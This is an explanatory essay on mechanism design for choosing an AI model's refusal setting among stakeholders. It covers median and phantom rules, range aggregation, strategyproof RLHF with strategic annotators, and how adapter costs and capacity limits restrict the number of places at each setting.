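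The organisation should also publish the phantoms before it sees any reports. If it already knew the nine reports, it could produce a setting of 63 by putting all eight phantoms at 63, and it could produce any other setting between 5 and 80 the same way.

If the organisation does not yet know how many stakeholders will take part, it can publish what Jennings and colleagues call a grading curve, which sets the phantoms' positions for any number of participants. They show that using the same curve for groups of every size is the only way to make an anonymous truthful rule consistent. Consistency means that if two separate panels would each choose 40, the combined panel chooses 40 too. Evenly spaced phantoms correspond to a straight-line curve.

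### How far from the best setting a rule can be

No rule gives a smaller total distance than the median. Every rule with n − 1 phantoms matches the median's guarantee for the worst-off stakeholder, whose distance from the setting is at most twice the smallest achievable. The setting always lies between the lowest and highest positions, so nobody is further from it than the distance between those positions, and even the best setting leaves somebody half that distance away. In the example, the cautious rule puts the setting 67 points from the stakeholder at position 5, which is within the guarantee because the best achievable is 37.5. Since all these rules share the guarantee, it doesn't help decide where to put the phantoms.

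No truthful rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee less than 2, even with only two stakeholders. Suppose they are at 0 and 100. A rule with a better guarantee must choose a setting strictly between them, say 60. Now suppose the second stakeholder is at 60 instead. To keep its guarantee, the rule must choose a setting strictly between 0 and 60. But the second stakeholder can report 100 and get exactly 60, so the rule is not truthful. The same argument works for larger groups if everyone else is at 0.

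A random rule improves the guarantee to 1.5, as Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*. They describe the problem on a line as essentially settled. The rule picks the lowest report with probability one quarter, the highest with probability one quarter, and the point halfway between them otherwise. In the example, it would put the model at 5, 80 or 42.5, and the worst-off stakeholder would on average be 56.25 points from the setting. The median leaves that person only 40 points away. The guarantee is for the worst possible group of stakeholders, so a rule with a better guarantee can still give a worse result for the group that the organisation actually has. The random rule is also truthful only for people who care about their average distance from the setting. Few organisations would want to set a deployed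 model's behaviour by drawing lots.

Measures of equality do distinguish between the phantom placements. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) compares rules using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equally well off and rises with inequality. A rule's score is 1 minus this index, so higher scores are better. Positions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person's welfare is 1 minus their distance from the setting. With n people, the best achievable score can be up to n times that of a rule that always picks the lowest report, and up to twice that of the median. With every phantom at the midpoint of the scale, the factor is at most 1.2, and no deterministic rule that is truthful, anonymous and Pareto optimal can guarantee a smaller factor.

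These guarantees all assume that a point of distance matters equally to everyone, but the phantom rules are truthful even without that assumption.

### Symmetric preferences and scales with gaps

A stakeholder has symmetric preferences if they always prefer whichever of two settings is closer to their position. If the organisation can rely on everyone's preferences being symmetric, there are fewer possible preferences and so fewer reasons to lie. Some rules that people could otherwise manipulate then become truthful.

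In an example adapted from Border and Jordan, the organisation sets the model at 75 on the refusal scale if anyone reports a position above 50, and at 25 otherwise. With symmetric preferences, someone at 60 prefers 75 to 25 and gets it by telling the truth, while someone at 45 prefers 25 and has no reason to pretend to be above 50. But someone at 45 who minds laxity more than strictness may prefer 75, and can get it by reporting 60. The rule also violates unanimity, since nine people who all want 40 get 25.

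Massó and Moreno de Barreda identify all the truthful rules for symmetric preferences. Each one is a generalized median rule, possibly with jumps. A jump removes an interval of settings, such as everything between 25 and 75. If the generalized median falls in the lower half of the interval, the rule chooses 25, and if it falls in the upper half, the rule chooses 75. The switch must come exactly halfway, where a person with symmetric preferences is indifferent between the two ends. No phantom, or b(S) in the min-max formula, may lie inside the interval, and the rule for breaking ties at the halfway point must never lower the setting when a report rises.

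If an organisation can use the whole scale and wants anonymity and Pareto optimality, allowing jumps adds no rules to the median rules with n − 1 phantoms. Jumps matter when parts of the scale are unavailable, as they were for the models that could reach only some of the target scores in tests of steering. Massó and Moreno de Barreda work through a case that would fit a model with a smooth response from 20 to 80 and only 0, 10 and 90 available outside that range.

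Suppose the organisation can deploy the model only at 20 or 70. It could collect positions on the full scale, take the median and round it to the nearest available level. In the example, the median of 40 becomes 20. If preferences are symmetric, so that each stakeholder prefers the level nearer their own position, nobody gains by misreporting. But if the stakeholder at 40 prefers 70 to 20, they can report 46, which makes the median 46 and the setting 70.

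A safer method is to ask each stakeholder to choose one of the available levels and take the median of the choices. The stakeholder at 40 then chooses 70, and 70 wins by five votes to four. Moulin's results also hold for an ordered list of levels. *Obvious group manipulations in voting (2026)* states the min-max version for peak-only rules under which every level is a possible outcome. The method needs only single-peaked preferences over the levels, which is what the ranking check tests. A stakeholder who is indifferent between two neighbouring levels loses nothing by naming either, although their choice may affect the result.

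Gaps in the scale also weaken the guarantees. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (Walsh, 2020) studies the rule that moves the median to the nearest available level. The gaps raise the rule's worst-case ratio to the best possible result from 1 to 3 for total distance, and from 2 to 3 for the greatest distance. No truthful rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio in either case.

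Suppose the model can only be set to 0 or 100, and five stakeholders prefer 49 while four prefer 100. The median is 49, which is closer to 0 than to 100, so the rule sets the model to 0. The distances between that setting and the stakeholders' preferences add up to 645 points, about 2.5 times the total of 255 if the model were set to 100. With more people, the ratio gets closer to 3.

Now measure a rule by the greatest distance between any stakeholder and the setting. Suppose the levels are 25 and 75, two stakeholders are at 49 and 51, and the rule chooses 25. The stakeholder at 51 prefers 75, so they would have a reason to lie if reporting 100 moved the setting to 75. A truthful rule must therefore also choose 25 when the positions really are 49 and 100. This leaves one stakeholder 75 points away, when a setting of 75 would have left nobody more than 26 points away. The same argument applies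 if the rule starts by choosing 75.

On some other measures there is no guarantee. Walsh shows that if the organisation wants to maximise the welfare of the worst-off person, counted as 1 minus distance, gaps in the scale can make any truthful rule that doesn't use chance arbitrarily worse than the best setting. Making more levels available before choosing a rule is therefore worth some engineering effort.

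### When a large minority loses

When five stakeholders want 0 and four want 100, the median is 0, which is the setting the four like least, although they make up 44% of the group. The result would be the same if the four had not taken part. The median of the original nine reports is less extreme only because one stakeholder happens to be at 40. If that stakeholder moved to 15, the median would fall to 15, and the top four would be 55 to 65 points from the setting.

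A majoritarian can answer that somebody has to lose and that fewer people lose this way. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but a scale has settings in between. With single-peaked preferences, all four losers prefer 44.4 to 0. Moving the setting from 0 to 44.4 would put it 44.4 points further from each of the five winners and 44.4 points closer to each of the four losers, so the total distance would rise by 44.4 points. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the organisation values keeping the minority's support.

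Some rules in Moulin's family do protect minorities. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* defines several levels of protection. The weakest, individual fair share, ensures that none of the nine stakeholders is more than 88.9 points from the setting. A truthful, anonymous rule that respects unanimity guarantees this if and only if all eight phantoms are between 11.1 and 88.9. The median doesn't guarantee it, because its phantoms are at 0 and 100.

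Evenly spaced phantoms also protect groups in proportion to their size. If m of the nine stakeholders share a position, the setting is at most 100 × (1 − m/9) points away from them. For the four at 100, this limit is 55.6 points, and a setting of 44.4 is exactly that far away. If the positions within a group differ by up to r points, the limit for each member rises by r points. Among truthful rules, only evenly spaced phantoms protect groups in this way.

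Putting all eight phantoms at 50 protects individuals even more strongly, because nobody is ever more than 50 points from the setting. But it gives a lone dissenter a lot of power. If eight stakeholders want 0 and one wants 60, the setting is 50. With evenly spaced phantoms it would be 11.1, which seems a fairer result when only one stakeholder in nine disagrees.

Phantoms can add a lot to the total distance when the minority is small, even if they are evenly spaced. With eight people at 0 and one at 100, the median is 0 and the total distance is 100 points. Evenly spaced phantoms raise the setting to 11.1 and the total to 177.8. The organisation would make eight people slightly worse off to make one slightly better off. This is easier to defend if the ninth person represents many users than if they represent only themselves.

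Evenly spaced phantoms also help an organisation whose stakeholders may suspect it of choosing the panel to suit itself. Replacing the stakeholder at 40 with another at 70 moved the median by 30 points, but with evenly spaced phantoms it moves the setting only from 44.4 to 55.6. Replacing one member of a panel of nine cannot move the setting by more than 11.1 points, because the phantoms are 11.1 points apart. When two camps of similar size disagree, this is a strong reason to prefer evenly spaced phantoms to the plain median, unless the organisation has promised to follow the majority.

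No placement of phantoms can help a minority just because its members care more than everyone else. If the four at 100 run poison hotlines and the five at 0 would barely notice the difference, the reports look the same as if the reverse were true. The organisation can allow for how much people care only by using what it already knows when it places the phantoms or chooses the panel.

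## Collecting stakeholders' positions

Every rule so far starts from a list of numbers, which the organisation has to collect from stakeholders. It can ask each stakeholder for a point on the scale or a range of acceptable settings, or it can estimate their position from their choices between model answers. Moulin's theorems apply directly only to points. People can find it easier to give a range or choose between answers, but both methods weaken the guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting.

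### Asking for a range

Ranges make most sense when the organisation wants to fix limits within which each business deploying the model can choose its own setting. Suppose three stakeholders would allow settings from 10 to 60, from 20 to 30 and from 40 to 50. If the organisation permitted every setting that a majority accepts, it would permit 25 and 45 but forbid 35, which only the first stakeholder accepts.

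*The Limits of Tolerance* avoids such gaps by treating the two ends of the range separately. Its endpoint rules take the p-th lowest of the lower ends and the q-th highest of the upper ends. To keep the ends from crossing, p + q can be at most one more than the number of people. With p and q both equal to 2, the three stakeholders get a range from 20 to 50. With both equal to 1, they get 10 to 60, which includes everything anyone accepts.

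Whether people report truthfully depends on how they compare ranges. Preferences over ranges are single-peaked if one range is best and other ranges improve as their ends move towards the ends of the best one. For example, someone who wants 30 to 60 prefers 40 to 70 over 50 to 90. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, identifies every truthful rule that uses only the reported ranges, and calls them Left-Right rules. They apply Moulin's min-max formula to both ends, with a fixed range for each group of stakeholders in place of a fixed number. Every anonymous Left-Right rule takes the median of the n reported ranges and n + 1 phantom ranges, separately for the lower and upper ends.

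Pareto optimality restricts rules for intervals far more than it restricts rules for points. Yu proves that a truthful, anonymous and Pareto optimal rule for intervals exists only when the number of people is odd, and that it must then take the plain median of the lower ends and the plain median of the upper ends.

Phantoms in the middle of the scale fail because they can produce an outcome that every stakeholder likes less than another range. Suppose one phantom range contains only the setting 50. Some stakeholders want to permit only 0 and the rest want to permit only 100, in proportions that make this phantom the outcome. All of them might prefer a range from 0 to 100. The first group would if they care mostly that the lower end is 0, and the second would if they care mostly that the upper end is 100. Yu shows that any phantom other than 0 or 100 has this kind of problem.

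An example with two people shows the problem with even numbers of participants. One wants to permit everything from 0 to 100, and the other only 50. The rule gives 0 to 50 if its phantom is at 0, and 50 to 100 if its phantom is at 100. In either case, both people might prefer the other range, but the rule cannot account for this because it uses only their favourite ranges.

An organisation that wants Pareto optimal limits therefore cannot use evenly spaced phantoms to protect a minority, although it could for a single setting. It also needs a reserve stakeholder, because a panel of nine loses the guarantee if one member drops out.

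Stakeholders can also gain by misreporting together. Suppose three stakeholders want 10 to 50, 20 to 60 and 30 to 70, so that the median range is 20 to 60. The first cares mainly about the lower end and the third mainly about the upper end. If both report 10 to 70, that becomes the median range, and each gets the end they care about. No group can gain this way under the median rule for points. Yu shows that a truthful range rule prevents it only if the rule fixes one end in advance or lets a single person choose within fixed limits.

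When the organisation needs one setting, asking each stakeholder for a single point is simpler and safer than asking for ranges and taking the midpoint of the median range, because a stakeholder can gain by misreporting a range. Suppose one stakeholder likes 60 best and accepts 10 to 70, while two others accept 20 to 50 and 40 to 80. The median range is 20 to 70, and its midpoint is 45. By reporting 60 to 70 instead, the first stakeholder changes the median range to 40 to 70 and moves the midpoint to 55, closer to 60. Lederer also observes in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* that once voters can name more than one alternative, it is no longer clear which rule to use.

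### Inferring positions from choices

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to name a number. Developers already train models on such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the people making the choices try to influence the result.

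In their setup, each of k annotators gives a weight to every feature of an answer, and the answer's value to them is the weighted sum. Each annotator sees n pairs of answers and picks one from each pair. The choices are noisy. If one answer is worth u more than the other to an honest annotator, they pick it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A dishonest annotator chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives the annotators the highest average welfare, judged by their true weights.

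One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, picks the answer with the highest total reported value when it has plenty of data. In an example with two annotators and two features, the first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second annotator cares only about the second feature.

| | Value to first annotator | Value to second annotator | Reported total, both honest | Reported total, first lies |
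|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first annotator lies by claiming to dislike the feature that the second one wants. This changes the model's choice from A to B and raises the first annotator's welfare from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works under MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to help the worst-off annotator.

One annotator can do much more damage by inventing a concern. Suppose the others care only about accuracy, and the model can give either an accurate answer or an elaborately formatted one. Nobody cares about formatting, but the formatted answer contains a little of something this annotator wants. If this annotator claims to care about formatting as much as all the others together care about accuracy, the model can end up giving the formatted answer, and total welfare falls almost to zero.

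### Why strategyproof training can do so badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare, so with nine annotators the limit is one ninth.

The proof uses a single prompt with several possible answers. Each answer has its own feature, so annotators can rank the answers in any order and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Under that theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one annotator or only ever choose between two fixed answers. Suppose there are nine annotators and the method follows the first, who values one answer at 1 and another at just under 1. The other eight value the first answer at 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first answer, for a total value of 1, when the second would have given almost 9. A method limited to two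 answers does even worse if nobody values either of them.

Randomising doesn't improve the bound. If every annotator has a different favourite but they all share a close second choice, choosing a random annotator's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given almost 9.

This bound is consistent with the median giving the smallest possible total distance on the refusal scale. Single-peaked preferences rule out most rankings, so a rule can be truthful without following one person or being limited to two options. The measure of welfare matters too. Suppose four stakeholders are spread between 0 and 30, one is at 50 and four are at 100, and each has a welfare of 1 at their own position but almost none five points away. These preferences are single-peaked, yet the median of 50 satisfies one person when 100 would satisfy four. The median is best for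 total welfare only if welfare falls in proportion to distance, at the same rate for everyone.

### A median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's choices most probable. The algorithm computes one for each annotator and surrounds it with a confidence set, a region that probably contains the weights behind the annotator's choices. For every possible combination of one point from each set, it takes the median of each feature's weight. It then chooses the model whose welfare is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

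The guarantees require that a developer can set each feature anywhere between two limits, independently of the others. The best model then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. An annotator who likes a feature whose median weight is negative already has a positive weight, and exaggerating it would not change the median's sign.

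Estimation errors reopen a small gap. An annotator who likes a feature only slightly may exaggerate, so that noise doesn't make the algorithm think they dislike it. With d features and probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds are:

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

welfare lost ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × C × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons reveal less about the models the developer could choose, and C is the corresponding figure for the best model alone. Halving the bound on the gain from lying takes four times as many comparisons per annotator. The second part of the welfare loss grows with the number of annotators. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep this part constant, or eight times as many in total.

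In a lopsided population, adding annotators does not bring the median weight closer to the mean, so the first part of the welfare loss does not shrink as it is meant to. If 60% of annotators give refusals a weight of −0.1 and 40% a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the mean is 0.34, however many annotators there are. The algorithm would then minimise refusals, although maximising them would give higher average welfare.

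The larger problem for the nine stakeholders is that the algorithm sets each feature to one of its limits, so it would never set a refusal feature to 40. Adding the square of the refusal rate as a second feature doesn't restore the guarantees, because a developer cannot set the refusal rate and its square independently.

An organisation can instead find each stakeholder's favourite among the five settings in the ranking check by asking them to choose between pairs of settings. If a stakeholder's preferences have a single peak and they prefer 50 to both 30 and 70, their favourite is 50. Two or three comparisons between neighbouring settings are always enough. The organisation then takes the median of the favourites. Any sequence of choices selects one of the five settings, so choosing dishonestly is no more useful than reporting a false point.

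### Wanting to be the chosen report

A median rule gives people who care about the setting no reason to misreport their positions. Paid annotators, though, may care more about their standing with the developer. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models annotators who take part in many rounds of training and want as much influence as possible over the combined result. In each round, they report how likely one answer is to be better than another.

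Under a median rule, these annotators want their own report to be the median. If the stakeholder at 80 had this aim, an honest report would have no chance of being chosen, but a report of 40 would have one. Once everyone reasons this way, they all report the same number, which gives each an equal chance. It could be any number, even one that none of them wants. If all nine report 63, anyone who switches to another number loses their chance of being chosen. Moulin's result doesn't apply, because these annotators rank outcomes by whose report is chosen.

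Hao and Duan propose weighting annotators by accuracy. After each round, the developer observes which answers customers preferred and multiplies each annotator's weight by 1 minus a constant times their mean squared error. An annotator who believes that customers will prefer an answer with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so they expect to keep the most weight by reporting honestly. Over T rounds, the total error exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most a constant multiple of √T, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. Under the mean or the median, it may not shrink. Their simulations support these results, but used randomly generated preferences instead of real annotators.

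Rewarding accuracy works for predictions, which later evidence can confirm or refute. A stakeholder who wants the model at 80 is stating a preference. If the organisation rewarded agreement with customers' later choices, this stakeholder would have a reason to report what customers want rather than their own position. The organisation should pay everyone the same fee, whatever they report, and should not treat the person whose report became the median as having won.

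### What people do in experiments

A strategyproof rule removes the reason to lie, but people may still report something false. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this with 120 participants in groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects, and participants earned more the closer the result was to an ideal division that the experimenters had assigned them. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and scales the three results to add up to 100.

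Across 288 group decisions under each rule, the mean never produced the result that honest votes would have, while the normalised median did in 13.54% of decisions. That share was 7.22% when participants knew only their own ideal and 24.07% when they knew everyone's, but the full-information rounds always came last, so practice may explain part of the rise.

These figures understate how well a median might do on one scale. Scaling the results can let people gain by lying. In two of the four sets of ideals the experimenters used, one participant could gain this way, but nobody in that position managed to. In the other two sets, one person held the median position on every project and honesty was an equilibrium. These two sets produced 37 of the 39 honest results. Even there, many participants who could not affect the result voted for something other than their ideal.

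On the refusal scale, a false report of this kind may not move the median, but an organisation that also used the reports to measure dissatisfaction would measure it wrongly. Coordinated false reports can be worse. If all nine report 90, the setting is 90 even though all of them would prefer 80, and none of them can change it alone.

One possible explanation is that it is hard to see that lying doesn't help under the median rule. Economists call a rule obviously strategyproof if the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that the median fails this test. The stakeholder at 80 could be honest and get a setting of 5, if everyone else reports 5, or lie and get 80, if everyone else reports 80. To see that the lie doesn't help, the stakeholder has to compare it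 with honesty while holding the other reports fixed.

Rules that pass the test are much less attractive. Under one, the organisation starts at 0 and raises the setting until somebody asks it to stop. Each person can see that they should ask when the setting reaches their own position and not before, but the nine stakeholders would end up with a setting of 5. The only other rules that pass and respect unanimity are built from this one, its mirror image and dictatorship. It is better to keep the median and explain it with examples in which one person tries several false reports while everyone else's reports stay fixed.

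In *Beyond Outcomes*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018) ran an experiment with groups of three on a single scale from 0 to 100. Some groups used the mean, and others used Median Approval, in which each person approves a range and every point in it gets a vote. The result is the point with half of all votes on either side. If three people approve 0 to 40, 30 to 50 and 30 to 90, the ranges have a combined length of 120, and 60 of that lies below 40, so the result is 40.

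Longer ranges carry more votes, so people have a reason to stretch them. In equilibrium, the person with the lowest position approves everything from 0 up to the result, and the person with the highest approves everything from the result up to 100. The reported ranges are therefore poor evidence of what people find acceptable. However, the method does get people to endorse the decision. Participants had approved the result in about 80% of cases, whereas when the mean was used, votes were on average a third of the scale away from the result.

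Louis and colleagues then let each participant propose a revision and carried out one chosen at random. Participants proposed a mixture of their own ideal and the group's decision, whereas a purely self-interested participant would have proposed only their ideal. They gave the decision a weight of about 30% after Median Approval and about 10% after the mean. The two methods had produced similar results, so this difference suggests that people defer more to a decision they have explicitly endorsed. An organisation could seek that endorsement separately, by fixing the setting at the median and then asking stakeholders whether they can accept it.

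### Who counts, and how many times

Anonymity means "one person, one vote", as Yu puts it, but a rule cannot detect whether two reports come from two people. Suppose the stakeholder at 80 enters two false identities, both also at 80. The eleven reports are now 5, 10, 12, 15, 40, 70, 72, 75, 80, 80 and 80, and the median rises from 40 to 70. The stakeholder at 5 could instead lower it from 40 to 15 in the same way. Strategyproofness does not prevent this, because nobody has misstated a position.

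Evenly spaced phantoms reduce the effect of false identities. With eleven reports and ten such phantoms, the two false identities at 80 raise the setting from 44.4 to 54.5. Putting every phantom at 50 removes the incentive to create false identities. The setting is then 50 whenever there are reports on both sides of 50, and otherwise it is the report closest to 50. Extra reports can only move it towards 50, and anyone who wants that can already achieve it with their own report. The drawback is that a lone dissenter can hold the setting at 50 when everyone else is on the other side. Checking identities, and allowing one report for each group of companies under common ownership, will usually have smaller drawbacks.

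The organisation may want to give some participants more weight than others. *The Limits of Tolerance* gives two reasons for doing so: some participants may have more expertise, and some may have greater bargaining power or legal rights. Doctors, for example, might deserve extra weight on a question about dosage. A weighted median stays truthful if the organisation fixes the weights before it sees the reports, because it is then one of Moulin's min-max rules. But small changes in the weights can change the result substantially. Giving three votes to the safety team, the stakeholder at 70, moves the setting from 40 to 70.

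Letting groups send representatives can have the same effect without explicit weights. For example, the nine stakeholders could form three groups, each group could report its own median, and the organisation could take the median of those three medians.

| Groups | Group medians | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 12 / 15, 40, 70 / 72, 75, 80 | 10, 40, 75 | 40 |
| 5, 70, 72 / 10, 75, 80 / 12, 15, 40 | 70, 75, 15 | 70 |

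Every person has one vote in both cases, and nobody gains by misreporting their position. But whoever draws up the groups decides whether the result is 40 or 70. An organisation that wants each stakeholder to count equally should pool the individual reports.

Abstention can also change the result. If the stakeholder at 80 doesn't report, the two middle positions are 15 and 40, and a rule that takes the lower one moves the setting from 40 to 15. If all four stakeholders at the top abstain, the setting is 12. Under a median with a fixed tie-breaking rule, reporting honestly never gives anyone a worse setting than abstaining. But reporting often makes no difference, so people with little time may reasonably abstain. If nurses are busier than lobbyists, the median of the reports received will favour the lobbyists. The organisation can pay people for their time and name substitutes from the same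 constituency in advance. It should not fill in missing reports itself, because each invented report has the same effect as a false identity.

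## Establishing whether places are limited and who gives them out

Once it has the nine positions, the organisation might ask why it has to choose between them. A setting is a small amount of data that software can easily copy. If the model can run at 12 for one stakeholder and at 75 for another, perhaps all nine can have what they want. Theorems about settings with limited places are relevant only if something prevents this, so the organisation first has to find out whether a limit exists and what it applies to.

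### What another setting costs

If the organisation uses activation steering, nine settings are just nine strengths for the same stored direction. Fine-tuned versions take more space. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers called an adapter. Where the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by W + AB, where A and B are so narrow that together they have far fewer entries than W. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that a serving system can keep one copy of the base model and process requests for many adapters together. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes businesses that run thousands of adapters on one shared model.

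Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* that a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 200 GB and each of its adapters about 2 GB. Adapters for nine settings would therefore need about 18 GB. A separate adapter for every whole number from 0 to 100 would take up only about as much memory as the model itself.

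Adapters for some models are much larger. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of an adapter as 0.21 GB for Llama3 8B and 6.18 GB for Qwen3 30B A3B. The Qwen3 model contains 128 sub-networks called experts, and its adapter has to adjust each of them. A memory of 100 GB holds 474 of the smaller adapters but only 16 of the larger. A request whose adapter is not in the processors' memory has to wait for room. In a test with 256 adapters and room for only a small share of them, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for an answer to begin, against a target of a quarter of a second.

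These costs limit how many settings the organisation can offer, but not how many people can use each one. If anything, a popular setting costs less per person. In production data from October 2025, Jaiswal and colleagues found that a company had deployed over a thousand adapters, and that for one of its models the five most used adapters received more than 70% of requests. An operator can merge each adapter this busy into its own copy of the base model and run that copy on dedicated servers.

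Memory requirements are also falling. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) keeps a shared part of the adapters permanently in memory and swaps only the small remainder, which cuts memory use by a factor of up to 16. For a panel of nine, the objection that copying settings takes few resources is therefore correct on most models.

If a setting affected only the person using it, the organisation should let each stakeholder choose their own. But a lax refusal setting can help a poisoner harm someone who has never used the model. An organisation may accept that risk for a few users it can watch but not for everyone. The number of places then depends on the risk and on how many users it can supervise, however cheap the copies are.

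### Shortages of computing capacity

Computing capacity can also limit the number of users. In September 2026 OpenAI paused new sign-ups and upgrades to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because demand for its Astra model exceeded capacity, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that two months earlier the Chinese developer Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model for the same reason. Large customers face shortages as well. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google was limiting Meta's use of its Gemini models.

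All three limits applied to a whole service and would have been the same whether the model refused 40% or 80% of borderline requests. If the organisation's servers can support only five of the nine stakeholders, adding a second setting creates no new places, because the two settings would share the same five places.

Some of these limits also restrict the amount of use rather than the number of people. Meta remained a customer and told its staff to conserve tokens, the units of text that developers meter. The $200 ChatGPT plan allows 20 times as much use as the Plus plan below it. An organisation that cannot support nine heavy users may be able to support nine lighter ones by giving each a smaller allowance. Everyone then has a place, so theorems about limits on the number of people do not apply.

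Shortages can also be brief. OpenAI's available computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, yet it paused sign-ups to a paid plan in both 2023 and 2026. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups have more capacity than they can use. The organisation should estimate how long a shortage will last before it designs a decision around it, because a queue may be a better response to a shortage of a few weeks.

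### Limits on one setting

The best evidence that developers restrict particular settings comes from cybersecurity, where the same request can help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less readily, for vetted users only. By August 2026, OpenAI had two levels of vetted access, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work such as simulated attacks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives the share of requests each version completed in a test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* describes the test as an internal evaluation on advanced cybersecurity requests.

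| Version | Requests completed | Rough equivalent on the refusal scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 98 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 5 |

The last column treats every uncompleted request as a refusal, though a model can also fail because it lacks skill. OpenAI trained the Cyber models to be more skilled as well as more willing, so a security firm may want a place for the skills alone. The firm's ranking of the versions would then be weak evidence of its position on refusals.

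Vetting alone does not limit the number of places. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams using "clear, objective criteria", and preferred automated checks to case-by-case decisions. If everyone who meets the criteria gets in, the organisation has an eligibility rule and nobody takes a place from anyone else. The capacity k, the largest number of people a setting can serve, is then as large as the eligible population.

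Early releases come closer to a cap on the number of users. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, while a broad release would follow for everyone else. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers in November 2026, and that OpenAI said it would extend access to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. Anthropic and Google also give vetted users capabilities that their public models may block, through the Glasswing and Fairwind programmes.

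Human supervision could impose a firmer cap. Suppose each deployment at a lax setting needs a reviewer for two days a week to read flagged conversations, and the organisation has two reviewers who each work five days. They can supervise five deployments, so k is 5. A third reviewer would raise it to 7. In a pilot, by contrast, the organisation might admit only five hospitals because it wants to see the results before admitting more. It should announce that number before it sees anyone's position, because otherwise it could pick one that keeps out a stakeholder it dislikes.

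### Four ways to give out places

Suppose the setting is 40 and has five places for nine stakeholders. The organisation needs an access rule to decide who gets a place if more than five want one.

Under best true fit, places go to the people whose true positions are closest to the setting, whatever they reported. *The Capacity Constrained Facility Location problem* (Aziz, Chan and colleagues, 2018) models a town that picks a site for a facility and lets residents decide whether to travel there. If more than k come, the closest get in, as they would if everyone set off at the same moment. In the example, the stakeholders at 10, 12, 15, 40 and 70 get places, and the one at 72 does not, being two points farther from the setting than the one at 70.

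Distance sorts people automatically on a street, but on a website a first-come, first-served rule favours whoever clicks fastest. To allocate places by best true fit, an organisation could let all nine stakeholders try the model for a week and keep the five whose actual work it suited best. But this evidence of their true positions appears only after the organisation has chosen the setting. If the organisation had the evidence earlier, it would not need to ask for reports.

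Under admission by report, the operator uses the stated positions to decide who gets in. For example, an application form might ask each business how readily the model should refuse, and software might admit the five whose answers are closest to 40. The stakeholder at 72 can then report 50. The median is still 40, but this stakeholder now appears only 10 points away and gets a place instead of the stakeholder at 10 or the one at 70. Aziz and colleagues compare this arrangement to issuing permits and prove that it cannot be truthful if it treats applicants even-handedly.

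The same problem can arise when there are enough places in total but they are split between several settings. *Facility Location Problem with Capacity Constraints* (Aziz, Chan and colleagues, 2019) studies operators who use reports to decide both where the settings go and which one each person gets. Suppose there are four places at setting 12 and five at setting 72. If five stakeholders prefer 12, one of them has to accept 72, and each has a reason to report whatever makes the operator send somebody else there.

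A developer might open a pilot to 200 clinics and choose 20 by lottery, so that each has a one in ten chance whatever position it reports. The developer still has to check for false identities.

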